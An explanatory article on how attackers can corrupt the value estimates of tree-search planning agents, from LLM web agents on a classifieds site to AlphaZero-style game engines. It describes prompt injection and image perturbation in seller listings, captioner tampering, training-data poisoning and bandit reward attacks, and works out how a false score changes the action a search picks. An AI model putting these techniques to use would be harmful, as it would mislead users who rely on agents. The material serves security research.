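# Adversarial attacks on value estimates in tree-search planning agents

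## How a tree-search agent uses value estimates, and where an attacker can reach them

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning system's input or training data to push its output toward what the attacker wants. Most research concerns one model with one output, such as an image classifier that mislabels a picture after someone slightly alters its pixels. Agents that plan by tree search are a less familiar target. They consider several possible actions, score how promising the resulting situations are, and use the scores to choose what to do. An attacker who can distort the scores can change what the agent does without altering the part that proposes actions. Few published experiments attack the scoring inside a running search. More attack a scorer on its own, and applying those results to an agent requires some care.

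Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000 on a classifieds site. The agent has three parts. A policy model proposes actions, such as typing "Toyota" into the search box, opening the cars category, sorting by price, or clicking on a listing, and often gives each action a probability, called a prior. A value function scores how promising a state is. A state is a situation the agent can be in, which here is roughly a page together with what the agent has typed and clicked to reach it. The score for one state is a value estimate, and a neural network trained to produce such scores is a value network. The search decides which states to look at next, when to stop, and which action to take. The number of candidate actions it considers at each state is the branching factor.

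### Best-first search on a website

Best-first search always expands the highest-scored state still waiting in a queue. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a version for web agents, and later attack work on such agents takes it as a target. Their value function has the form

$$v_t = f_v(I, \{o_1, \dots, o_t\}) \in [0,1]$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $o_1$ to $o_t$ are the observations the agent has made so far, and $v_t$ estimates the expected reward of the current state, with 1 for a state that fulfils the instruction. The formula has observations in it, and not the state itself, because part of a website's state (its database entries, for instance) is hidden from the agent. All the value function has to go on is what the pages show.

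The search starts from the page the agent is on and repeats five steps.

1. It takes the state with the highest priority out of the queue and goes there. On a website this means resetting to the start and replaying the actions that lead to the page, since the browser's back button can lose the scroll position or half-typed text.
2. The value function scores the page. Call the score $v_p$. A counter of scored pages goes up by one.
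3. If $v_p$ beats the best score so far, this page becomes the best state.
4. If $v_p$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, or the counter reaches the budget $c$, the search stops and the agent goes to the best state it has found.
5. Otherwise, if the page lies within the maximum depth $d$, the policy model proposes $b$ actions. The agent carries out each one and puts the resulting page into the queue with priority $v_p$.

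In step 5, a new page enters the queue with its parent's score because the search has not scored the new page yet. Koh and colleagues did this to save time, since scoring every child at once would have required many more resets of the site. All the links the agent tries from one results page therefore have equal priority in the queue, and a listing's own score counts only once the search returns to it. That score can then make the listing the best state or end the search. If the search continues, the score sets the priority of the pages reached from the listing.

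In the main experiments, $b$ and $d$ were both 5 and the budget $c$ was 20. A full tree of that size has thousands of pages, so the value estimates mostly determine which pages the agent never looks at. The search also isn't guaranteed to end on a page with a high score. In one worked example, it used its whole budget and committed to the best path it had, which scored 0.68 and happened to be correct.

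The score comes from a prompted language model, GPT-4o in most of the experiments. The prompt contains the instruction, the most recent screenshots, the agent's past actions, any reply it has given the user, and the current web address. The model judges whether the task has succeeded (1), has failed but is on the right track (0.5), or has otherwise failed (0). Koh and colleagues averaged 20 samples of this judgment. If 8 samples were success, 6 were on the right track and 6 were failure, the page would score $(8 + 3)/20 = 0.55$.

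A test on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of simulated shopping, forum and classifieds sites, shows how much the agent depends on its value function. The policy model was GPT-4o throughout, and only the value function changed. The agent succeeded on 24.5% of tasks without search, 30.0% with the weaker LLaVA model as value function, 37.0% with GPT-4o, and 43.5% with the benchmark's own true reward. These are 2024 models and the absolute figures are out of date, but the spread is still informative because it comes from differences in the value function's quality, with nobody trying to corrupt it.

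### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree by repeated simulations and averages value estimates along the paths taken. The most relevant version here is the one used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a board position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a vector of move probabilities, which serve as the priors, and $v$ estimates the expected outcome of the game.

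Each simulation begins at the root of the tree, which is the position on the board, and walks downwards. At every position along the way it selects a move by a rule known as PUCT. *Chess AI* (2021), a comparison of chess programs, gives AlphaZero's form of the rule as

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s_t,a) + C(s_t)\,P(s_t,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s_t,b)}}{1+N(s_t,a)} \right]$$

$$C(s) = \log\frac{1+N(s)+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}} + c_{\text{init}}$$

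$s_t$ is the position reached after $t$ steps down the tree, and $a$ is a candidate move. $Q(s_t,a)$ is the average of the value estimates that earlier simulations backed up through that move, and $P(s_t,a)$ is the network's prior for it. $N(s_t,a)$ is the move's visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through it. The sum runs over all moves $b$ available in the position, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position. $C(s)$ controls how strongly the search explores, and $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{init}}$ are constants.

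The formula adds two terms. $Q$ favors moves that have looked good so far. The other term favors moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, sets the constants to 19,652 and 1.25. With these values, $C(s)$ rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so it can be treated as nearly constant. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that the Go program KataGo fixes it at 1.1.

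Suppose a position has two moves, with values running from 0 (a sure loss) to 1 (a sure win). Move A has a prior of 0.6, 12 visits and an average value of 0.55. Move B has a prior of 0.4, 4 visits and an average value of 0.50. With $C$ at 1.25, A scores $0.55 + 1.25 \times 0.6 \times 4/13 \approx 0.78$ and B scores $0.50 + 1.25 \times 0.4 \times 4/5 = 0.90$. The simulation goes through B, despite its slightly lower average value, because the search has tried B less often than its prior warrants.

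When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it (expansion) and the network scores it (evaluation). Then comes the backup, the rule that passes value estimates from deeper states up to the action under judgment. For every move on the path the search updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)+G}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad N(s,a)\leftarrow N(s,a)+1$$

In a board game, $G$ is the value estimate of the newly added position from the point of view of the player who made the move. A position worth 0.8 to one player is worth 0.2 to the other. If the simulation through B ends in a position worth 0.80, B's average rises from 0.50 to $(4 \times 0.50 + 0.80)/5 = 0.56$, and B now has 5 visits.

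The program chooses a move after a fixed number of simulations, which was 800 per move in AlphaZero's training. In match play it takes the move with the most visits at the root, while during training it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits. In both cases, the value estimates affect the choice only through the visit counts, which also depend on the priors.

MCTS differs from the web search in two ways that matter to an attacker. First, Koh and colleagues' best-first search has no backup, so a bad score deep in the tree never revises the score of the page that led there. The only thing passed between neighbouring pages is the priority a child inherits. MCTS averages every new estimate into the values of all the moves above it, and the effect of a false estimate depends on the details of the averaging. Second, when AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the real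 result instead of the network's estimate. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the documentation of an open-source chess engine built on the same method, describes the same rule. MuZero does not follow this rule, since it plans inside a learned model of the game and uses the predicted value even past the final position. A web agent has no rules that determine when its task is done, so in Koh and colleagues' search the value function both guides the search and judges whether the task is complete.

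### Where the value function comes from

A prompted value model needs no training of its own. Its assessment of a page is the underlying language model's response to a prompt, so it presumably shares that model's weaknesses, including a tendency to follow instructions in the material it is supposed to assess.

AlphaZero's value estimates come from self-play. The program plays against itself, the rules supply an outcome $z$ at the end ($-1$ for a loss, 0 for a draw, $+1$ for a win), and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

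$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term moves the value estimate towards the actual outcome. The middle term moves the priors towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the search's visit distribution, and the last term keeps the parameters small ($c$ is a weighting constant, unrelated to the search budget above). Since one network produces $v$ and $\mathbf{p}$ from the same board, an altered board can distort both at once. When an attacked Go program then plays a terrible move, determining whether the value or the prior caused it takes extra work.

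Language models can also be trained as value functions. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, without true rewards, to score states, which are web pages in a shopping task and partial solutions in a number puzzle. The training target for a state $s$ is $\gamma \max_a V(s'_a)$, where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, $V$ is the model's current estimate and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The model thus learns from its own estimates one step ahead and from a written reason for each. A process reward model (PRM) is another value function of this kind. It scores the individual steps of a chain of reasoning, and a search over partial solutions can use those scores as its value estimates.

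In robot planning, *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict success from the internal features of a frozen model that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Each state in a successful attempt has the training target $0.99^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of decisions left in the attempt, and each state in a failed attempt has the target 0. The search then uses a PUCT-style rule in which the small network's estimate for the next state replaces $Q$, with no averaging over the states below it.

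The same papers give some idea of where explicit value-guided search is used today. It is well established in game engines such as Lc0 and KataGo, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MuZero's search in the same four phases of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. In robotics, the evidence comes from simulation. Across five groups of manipulation tasks, Ren and colleagues' planner matched a version without a value function at the shorter time limit (both 87.4%) and beat it at the longer one (91.6% to 88.4%). For reasoning and web tasks, research systems such as Mendes and Ritter's use it. None of these sources documents a commercial web agent that runs such a search, so the threat to the classifieds errand is for now limited to research prototypes.

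### Where an attacker can get in

The most exposed point is the observation. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, assume an attacker who is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, and can edit only their own listing. The rest of the site, the user's instruction, and the agent's prompts and parameters are out of reach. A seller with text access adds one piece of text to the listing, while one with image access alters one picture, shifting each pixel value by at most 16/256, which people generally do not notice. The picture covers roughly 5% of the page as the agent sees it. Either change appears in a screenshot once the agent opens the listing, and Koh and colleagues' value function relies mainly on screenshots.

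In Go the observation is the board, which an attacker cannot alter invisibly. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore let the attacker add one or two stones where they do not affect who is winning.

Some agents pass the observation through a preprocessor before any other component gets it. For example, an agent whose language model cannot take images needs a captioner, a smaller model that turns each picture into a line of text. Whoever controls the caption controls the information later components get about the picture. Wu and colleagues represent an agent as a graph of components connected by information flows. In such a graph, the captioner is upstream of the policy model, but whether it is also upstream of the value function depends on the implementation. In Koh and colleagues' implementation, the policy model gets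 the captions, while the value function gets the screenshots directly. However, the value prompt also includes the agent's past actions and its reply to the user, both written by the policy model, so a misled policy model could in principle pass a false claim to the value function. Koh and colleagues were not studying attacks, so how well this would work is a guess.

An attacker can also exploit value estimates without tampering with any input. A value network is reliable only in states similar to those it was trained on, and an opponent can choose moves that lead to unfamiliar ones. *Adversarial policies* are agents trained to do this. The agent under attack is called the victim, and the agent trained to exploit it is the adversary. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes such an attack on KataGo, whose value output was trained to predict the winner from games KataGo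 played against itself. Every position the victim encounters is legal, and the victim observes it correctly. The problem is also well known in settings without an adversary. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero-style agents in small mazes and then moved the gaps in the walls, which made the network's values wrong for the changed maze.

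Finally, an attacker may reach the value function before deployment, through its training data or weights. The training set can be small. Mendes and Ritter needed about 1,500 examples from 50 shopping tasks, and Ren and colleagues used between roughly 7,800 and 18,800 per group of tasks. The value network in Ren and colleagues' system has about 2.4 million parameters and is separate from the frozen robot model, so an attacker could in principle replace it without changing the policy. Neither paper tests this kind of attack.

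### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the target model's parameters, and can compute how each pixel of an image affects the output and adjust the pixels accordingly. An attacker with black-box access does not know the parameters, and has to use trial and error or write text that they expect the model to obey (prompt injection). An attacker can have white-box access to one part of an agent and only black-box access to another. Wu and colleagues point out that captioners and similar preprocessors often run on the user's side, so an attacker may well have white-box access to them even when the main language model is a closed commercial service.

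Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to perform worse in any way, such as by failing to find the cheapest red Toyota. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular outcome. Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks with targeted goals. In some, the attacker tries to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. In others, the attacker tries to make the agent do something, such as choose that item or put it in the cart. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designed or retrained it with a particular defence in mind.

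For a search agent there is one more distinction to make, between a value attack, whose aim is to make the value estimate wrong, and a policy attack, whose aim is to make the proposed or chosen action wrong. Lan and colleagues give definitions precise enough to test. Let $s$ be the original board and $s'$ the board with the extra stones. Write $v$ for the value estimate of the program under attack, and $V$ for that of an examiner, a strong program that searches with 800 simulations and stands in for the truth. The extra stones have to leave the examiner's verdict nearly unchanged. A value attack then succeeds if

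$$|v(s) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad\text{and}\quad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$$

The two thresholds $\eta$ say how close counts as right and how far counts as wrong. In words, the program judged the original board correctly and misjudges the altered one. For a policy attack they compare what the program's preferred move is worth, again by the examiner's reckoning:

$$|Q(s,a^*_s) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad\text{and}\quad |Q(s',a^*_{s'}) - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$$

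where $a^*_s$ is the move the program recommends on board $s$ and $Q$ is the examiner's value for playing it. A changed move is not enough, since a Go position often has several good ones. The new move has to throw something away.

Neither condition implies the other. A program can misjudge its winning chances badly and still play the right move, if it misjudges all the alternatives by a similar amount. It can also play a losing move for reasons other than a false value estimate. In one of their KataGo examples, Lan and colleagues attribute the mistake to the good move's prior, which was so low that 50 simulations never revealed the move's worth. In addition, the condition for a value attack concerns the network's raw output on a single board, before any search.

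## How search turns a false value into a chosen action

Distorting one value estimate may not change what the agent does, because the search compares that estimate with others, may average it with hundreds more, and may never reach the state it belongs to. The rule that turns scores into an action determines how large the error must be, and where in the tree it must occur, to change the agent's choice. Much of this can be worked out arithmetically from the rules themselves. The relevant theorems and experiments come mostly from neighbouring fields, where researchers attacked simpler learners or studied searches whose scorers were inaccurate without any tampering.

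### Choosing the highest score

Suppose three listings on the classifieds site have clean scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent takes the highest. The attacker sells the third. If the attack raises its score by 0.4, the listing reaches 0.7 and nothing changes. If the attack raises it by 0.6, the listing reaches 0.9 and the agent picks it. More generally, let $v_i$ be the clean score of action $i$ and $e_i$ the error that the attack adds to it. The attacker's target $k$ wins when

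$$v_k + e_k > \max_{j \neq k}\,(v_j + e_j)$$

An attacker who can alter only the target's score must raise it by more than its gap to the best rival, which is 0.5 here. An untargeted attacker needs a smaller error, since raising the second listing's score or lowering the first's by more than 0.2 is enough to make the agent miss the best offer.

This condition depends only on differences between actions, so an error common to all the actions cancels out. A larger error doesn't necessarily do more damage. An error of 0.05 can reverse the ranking of two listings at 0.80 and 0.78, while an error of 0.45 raises the listing at 0.3 to only 0.75, still below both.

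Scores usually have a ceiling as well. In the web search of Koh and colleagues, the maximum score is 1, and a new page replaces the best page so far only if it scores strictly higher. Once a genuine listing has scored 1, no attack on a later listing can displace it. Each score is the average of 20 judgments worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a listing would score 0.3 without the attack and the best page so far has scored 0.8. The attack must raise the listing's total from 6 points to at least 16.5, which means changing at least 11 of the 20 judgments, so text that changes the model's judgment only occasionally would not be enough.

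### Getting the harmful action onto the list

A false score can affect the search only if the search reaches the scored state, and the search reaches only states that follow from actions the policy model proposes. If the policy model proposes the harmful action with probability 5% on each independent draw, the action appears at least once in $n$ draws with probability $1 - 0.95^n$.

| Draws | Probability that the harmful action appears |
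|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

Without search, this agent takes the harmful action 5% of the time. With five draws and an attack that always makes the value function rate that action highest, it takes the action 23% of the time, even though the policy model is unchanged. If the value function were accurate, the search would discard the harmful action and the extra draws would do no harm. The relative effect is larger when the harmful state lies two such actions away. Single draws then reach it 0.25% of the time, while five draws at each step reach it about 5% of the time, provided the search follows that path.

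These figures are idealised because real agents remove duplicates. Koh and colleagues' agent samples 20 outputs, counts how often each action occurs, and keeps the five most frequent. An action with a probability of 5% appears about once in 20 samples. It is kept if the samples contain few other distinct actions, but dropped if five others appear at least twice each. Its chance of being kept by that agent is therefore at most 64%.

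Considering more actions can also make the search overestimate the action it chooses, even without an attacker. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error is positive. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 0.85. The average rises to 1.16 with five options and 1.87 with 20, the number of pages Koh and colleagues' search may score. These figures are for the worst case, in which all the options are equally good. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, which remains true after a correction to the paper (Smith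 and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the simulated figures.

The curse both helps and hinders an attacker. A search that picks the maximum already favours states with positive errors, so the attacker only has to supply one. But unattacked states have positive errors too, and the false score has to exceed the highest of their scores. If 20 equally good pages have scoring noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score among them will be about 0.19 above the true value on average, so the false score must be higher by the same amount. A wider search is more likely to include the harmful action, but it also makes it harder for a single false score to win.

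The calculation is only approximate for a tree because it assumes independent errors. Pages reached from the same listing share most of their content, so their errors are probably correlated, and 20 pages behave like fewer independent draws. Correcting for random error also doesn't stop a deliberate attack. Shrinking all the estimates by the same proportion towards a common mean can remove the average disappointment, but it leaves their order unchanged, so the false score is still the highest.

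### How best-first search magnifies one score

In best-first search, an action with a false score can be chosen even when a rival would score higher, because the search stops once a score reaches the threshold $\theta$. For example, a results page might score 0.6 and link to five listings, which all wait in the queue with their parent's priority of 0.6. The correct listing would score 1.0, the attacker's listing deserves 0.3 but scores 0.95, and $\theta$ is 0.9. The search would choose the correct listing if it scored all five, but it stops at the first one that reaches 0.9, so it chooses the attacker's listing whenever it opens that listing before the correct one. If ties are broken at random, this happens half the time.

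With a threshold, an error that raises every page's value by the same amount can also end the search at the first mediocre page, by lifting that page over the threshold. The same error would not change how the pages rank against each other.

A false score below the threshold still affects the queue. Suppose the attacker's listing scores 0.85. The pages behind it (the seller's profile, the enlarged photo, the contact form) enter the queue at 0.85, ahead of the four honest listings waiting at 0.6. With a branching factor of 5, the search spends five of its 20 scorings on these pages before it returns to the honest listings. If the five pages get accurate low scores, their children go to the back of the queue and the search moves on to the honest listings. If the attacker's text also appears on the five pages, their children enter the queue ahead of the honest listings too. There can be up to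 25 of these children, more than the remaining budget, so the search may never open another listing.

This procedure never revises a score. The listing at 0.85 remains the best state found until another page scores higher, even if the pages reached through it turn out badly. If a page's score is falsely low, its children go to the back of the queue, and with a budget of 20 the search will often end before it reaches them.

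### Averaging

Monte Carlo tree search handles errors differently because it averages. If $N$ simulations have gone through a move and $m$ of them ended in states whose value estimates carry an error $e$, the move's average shifts by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{m}{N}\,e$$

An error of 0.6 in one of a move's 100 visits shifts the move's average value by 0.006, while the same error in 40 of those visits shifts it by 0.24. If the better of two moves leads by 0.2 without the attack, an error of 0.6 has to affect more than a third of the visits to the worse move to overcome that lead.

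An error in one state's value estimate fades as the search continues, unless the states below share it. Tamassia and Böhmer write the backup as a recursion in which, after $N$ visits, the network's own estimate for a state counts for $1/N$ of that state's average and the rest comes from the states below. After 100 visits, a false estimate has a weight of 1%. If the attacker's change persists in the states below, as a sentence in a listing does on every page that displays it, each new visit adds the error again, and the combined weight of the false estimates stays near 100%. Planners that do not average lack this protection against isolated errors. The robot planner of Ren and colleagues uses the estimate for the next state instead of an average, so the full error enters the comparison at once.

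A persistent change can also work against the attacker. Lan and colleagues add extra stones to the Go board before the search begins, so the stones appear in every position it examines. They change the chosen move only if they distort the estimates for some continuations more than others, because an error that raises every move's estimate by about the same amount cancels out when the search compares moves.

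In two-player games, the opponent's replies further reduce the influence of value errors. Suppose a position has a falsely high value for Black. If White can avoid that position, the search runs few simulations through it, because it assumes White will choose moves that are bad for Black. The error gets a large weight only if the positions after all of White's good replies are overvalued for Black.

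Averaging also dilutes accurate values that show a move is bad. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes earlier findings that UCT, the most widely used form of MCTS, tends to misjudge shallow traps, which are positions where the opponent has a short forced win. The line of play that refutes a move into such a trap is one path among many, so until the search concentrates on it, it affects the average as little as an isolated false value would.

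### Inflated and deflated branches

The share of affected visits changes during the search because value estimates influence which branches are visited. An inflated branch attracts more visits, which lead to deeper states. If the value function scores those states accurately, the branch's average value falls, correcting the error. A deflated branch gets few visits, so the search gathers little evidence that could raise its value, and the error tends to persist.

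A PUCT search with two moves and an exploration constant of 1.5 shows how long neglect can last. The favoured move has a prior of 0.99 and an average value $q$. The other has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, and the search counts unvisited moves as worth 0. After $n$ visits, all to the favoured move, the search tries the neglected one when

$$1.5 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{n} \;>\; q + 1.5 \times 0.99 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}$$

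If the favoured move is worth 0.5, the search tries a neglected move after about 1,300 visits. If a false estimate puts the favoured move at 0.9, this takes about 3,800 visits. The bonus for a neglected move grows with the square root of the visits, so the number of visits needed grows roughly with the square of the favoured move's estimated value.

With AlphaZero's 800 simulations, the search would never try the neglected move, whether or not someone had corrupted the favoured move's value. The neglected move's prior is so low that any value above about 0.37 for the favoured move is enough to exclude it. With, say, 2,000 simulations, the false estimate would stop the search from trying a move it would otherwise have tried.

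The result also depends heavily on the value the search assigns to unvisited moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, assigning 0 to an untried move treats it as a sure loss. If the search instead gave untried moves the favoured move's value, $q$ would cancel out of the comparison, and the neglected move would get its first visit after about 100 visits, whether the estimate was true or false.

Deflating a move's value is a much smaller problem when the move has a decent prior. Suppose a move has one visit and a false value of 0.1, while its rival has a value of 0.5. If their priors are equal, the search returns to the deflated move after about five total visits, but if the deflated move's prior is 0.01, this takes about 3,200. An attacker who wants to steer the search away from a good move therefore gains most when the policy model already gives that move a low prior.

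Search can also correct an inflated branch too late. AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, and later simulations cannot take visits away. In a search of 800 simulations, a move with 401 visits will be played even if the remaining simulations show that its value was false. Tamassia and Böhmer describe another delay, in a maze where a once-open door is now shut. In its plan, the agent bumps into the door, stays in the same square, and gets the same outdated value again. Bumping carries no penalty, so only the discount on later rewards lowers the estimate, and it does so slowly. More visits help only if they reach states with new information.

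### Attacks on bandit algorithms

There is a worked-out theory of attacks on a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. A common rule for this problem, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and an exploration bonus, where the bonus shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. UCT applies the same rule at every position in the tree:

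$$\arg\max_a \left[\bar{Q}(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}\,\right]$$

where $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the average value of move $a$ in position $s$, $n(s)$ and $n(s,a)$ count the visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, analysed an attacker who intercepts the learner's rewards. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the resulting reward, and may subtract some amount before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pull one inferior arm almost always, while keeping the sum of all the changes small.

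The simplest attack subtracts a constant from every reward except the target's. Jun and colleagues prove that it succeeds if the constant exceeds the largest gap in true reward between the target and any other arm, and fails if the constant is smaller, because another arm still looks better. This condition is the same as for choice by maximum, although this learner averages rewards and explores. But an attacker who does not know the true rewards cannot tell how large the constant must be.

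Their main attack avoids this problem by adapting. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to hold that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin covers the statistical uncertainty in the averages plus an extra amount $\Delta_0$ of the attacker's choosing. With high probability, over $T$ rounds with reward noise of size $\sigma$, the learner then pulls each of the other arms no more than

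$$2 + 9\,(\sigma/\Delta_0)^2\,\log T$$

times. The target gets all the remaining rounds, and the total cost grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In a simulation with two arms and 10 million rounds, the learner pulled the worse arm in all but two rounds under attack, against 156 times without one. Most of the cost came early. The first few changes dragged down the better arm's average so far that the worse arm looked best for a long time afterwards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* presents a cheaper attack, with a cost that grows as $\sqrt{\log T}$, and *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also proves the first lower bound on what such an attack must cost.

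The guarantee is weaker at the scale of one search but still substantial. With 800 rounds, five arms and $\Delta_0$ equal to $\sigma$, each of the four other arms gets at most 62 pulls, which leaves the target at least 552. Several of the guarantee's assumptions fail in tree search, even though a root position in UCT resembles a bandit with one arm per move.

The bandit attacker acts in every round, after seeing what the learner did. A seller who edits a listing commits to one change in advance. This is closer to the constant attack, which needs an error larger than an unknown gap. Jun and colleagues also let the attacker subtract any amount and say that bounded rewards would require a new analysis, but value estimates are bounded. Each arm in a bandit has a fixed average reward, while the average value of a move in a tree changes as the search deepens and visits better replies more often.

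The effort an attack requires also changes. In the bandit, lowering the rivals' estimates takes little effort because a successful attack leaves them with few pulls. Raising the target's estimate takes much more, because the attacker must intervene at every pull of the target, which happens in nearly every round. A seller cannot edit the other listings, so the only option is to raise the estimate for their own, but after one edit every later reading of the listing repeats the error with no further effort. The low-effort attack in Jun and colleagues' analysis fits an attacker who controls something all the estimates pass through, such as the value network's weights.

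UCT tries every move at least once because it gives unvisited moves an infinite bonus. AlphaZero-style programs use PUCT instead, and a low prior can keep a move from being tried before the search ends. An attacker can exploit this, and the theory of UCB does not cover it.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

More search does not always remedy a bad value estimate, even though it brings in more evidence. Since around 1980, researchers studying game trees have found cases in which deeper search leads to worse decisions with no attacker involved. They call this lookahead pathology.

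In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) studied a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a square grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If it holds a one, the player who moved last wins. The natural value function counts the ones on the remaining board. Nau used minimax search, which scores the positions at a fixed depth and passes the scores up by taking the maximum on one player's turns and the minimum on the other's. He calculated how often it finds the winning move when exactly one of the two available moves wins.

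For comparison he simulated 3,200 games at each length with the same rules but a different way of filling the board. Each branch of the game tree adds or subtracts one point of strength, and the final squares depend on the total, so neighbouring positions have similar values. These are the results with ten moves left to play:

| Search depth | Correct choice, unrelated neighbours | Correct choice, similar neighbours |
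|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% |
| 8 | 58% | 98% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

When neighbours are unrelated, search to depth 8 does little better than a coin toss, although the value function is much more accurate near the end of the game than ten moves before it. Search to depth 9 determines the outcome exactly. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) summarizes the early findings as showing that minimax amplifies errors in the value estimates. The optimizer's curse repeats at each level, because maximizing selects estimates that are too high and minimizing selects estimates that are too low.

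Chess and checkers programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper. Nau's comparison suggests this is because a strong position in these games usually leads to other strong positions. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) later reported pathology in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of that work, pathology is worst when the branching factor is high, neighbouring states are not very similar, and the value function takes few distinct values.

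In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) found that the effect of deeper search also depended on where in the tree the value function recognised wins. Deeper search made his program worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. AlphaZero has some protection against this because it uses real results at the end of a game, while a web agent with no independent test of success has none.

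Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT, which averages value estimates, can show the same pathology. They built artificial games in which a winning player always has at least one move that keeps the win, and every other move loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. For each setting they generated 500 games and gave UCT budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. With $\gamma = 1$, more search made decisions worse for every branching factor, value function and exploration constant they tried. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the effect appeared mainly in wide trees and searches that explored a lot, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it almost vanished. In chess they estimated critical rates above 0.9 for 40–50% of the positions they sampled, but did not test whether more search makes UCT worse there.

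They also prove that it can happen when every single value estimate is correct. The theorem needs an enormous exploration constant, at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for a budget of $N$ nodes, which is about 330 for 100 nodes. In their experiments pathology appeared at much lower constants, and the mechanism matters more than the bound. A search that explores evenly averages over good and bad replies alike, so the difference between a winning and a losing move gets lost. Their equations imply that the difference in the share of winning positions behind two moves shrinks at each level by the factor

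$$k = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

where $b$ is the branching factor. With $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 5$, $k$ is 0.2. Nguyen and Ramanujan score a win as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, so two moves start with a gap of 2. One level down the averages differ by 0.4, two levels down by 0.08, and three levels down by 0.016.

This matters for attacks, which Nguyen and Ramanujan did not study, because the clean gap that an error must overcome shrinks with depth, while an error that affects a whole subtree does not. In this example, an error of 0.1 throughout the losing branch would be enough to reverse the averages at the second level. This inference holds only for a search that spreads its visits evenly, since a search that concentrates on the best replies preserves more of the gap.

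Most of this literature concerns two-player games, whereas a web agent has no opponent choosing every second move. But pathology also occurs in single-agent search, and *Thinking Too Much* calls it a practical problem in pathfinding, not only a theoretical one. The explanations for it conflict. In small artificial trees, a value function prevented the pathology if it never overestimated the cost of reaching the goal and was consistent from state to state. In the eight-puzzle, other researchers found that pessimistic value functions, which overestimate that cost, prevented it. It is hard to tell from these results whether a web agent's scorer would cause the pathology.

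### Wider search with imperfect scorers

Language-model reasoning offers a more direct test, because many systems search over partial solutions and use a learned scorer, or verifier, to choose which ones to continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) identifies wrong selections by imperfect verifiers as the root cause of poor scaling in such searches. The verifiers made these errors without being attacked. One was a process reward model, and the other was an outcome-supervised value model, which learns to score partial solutions from whether the final answers were right.

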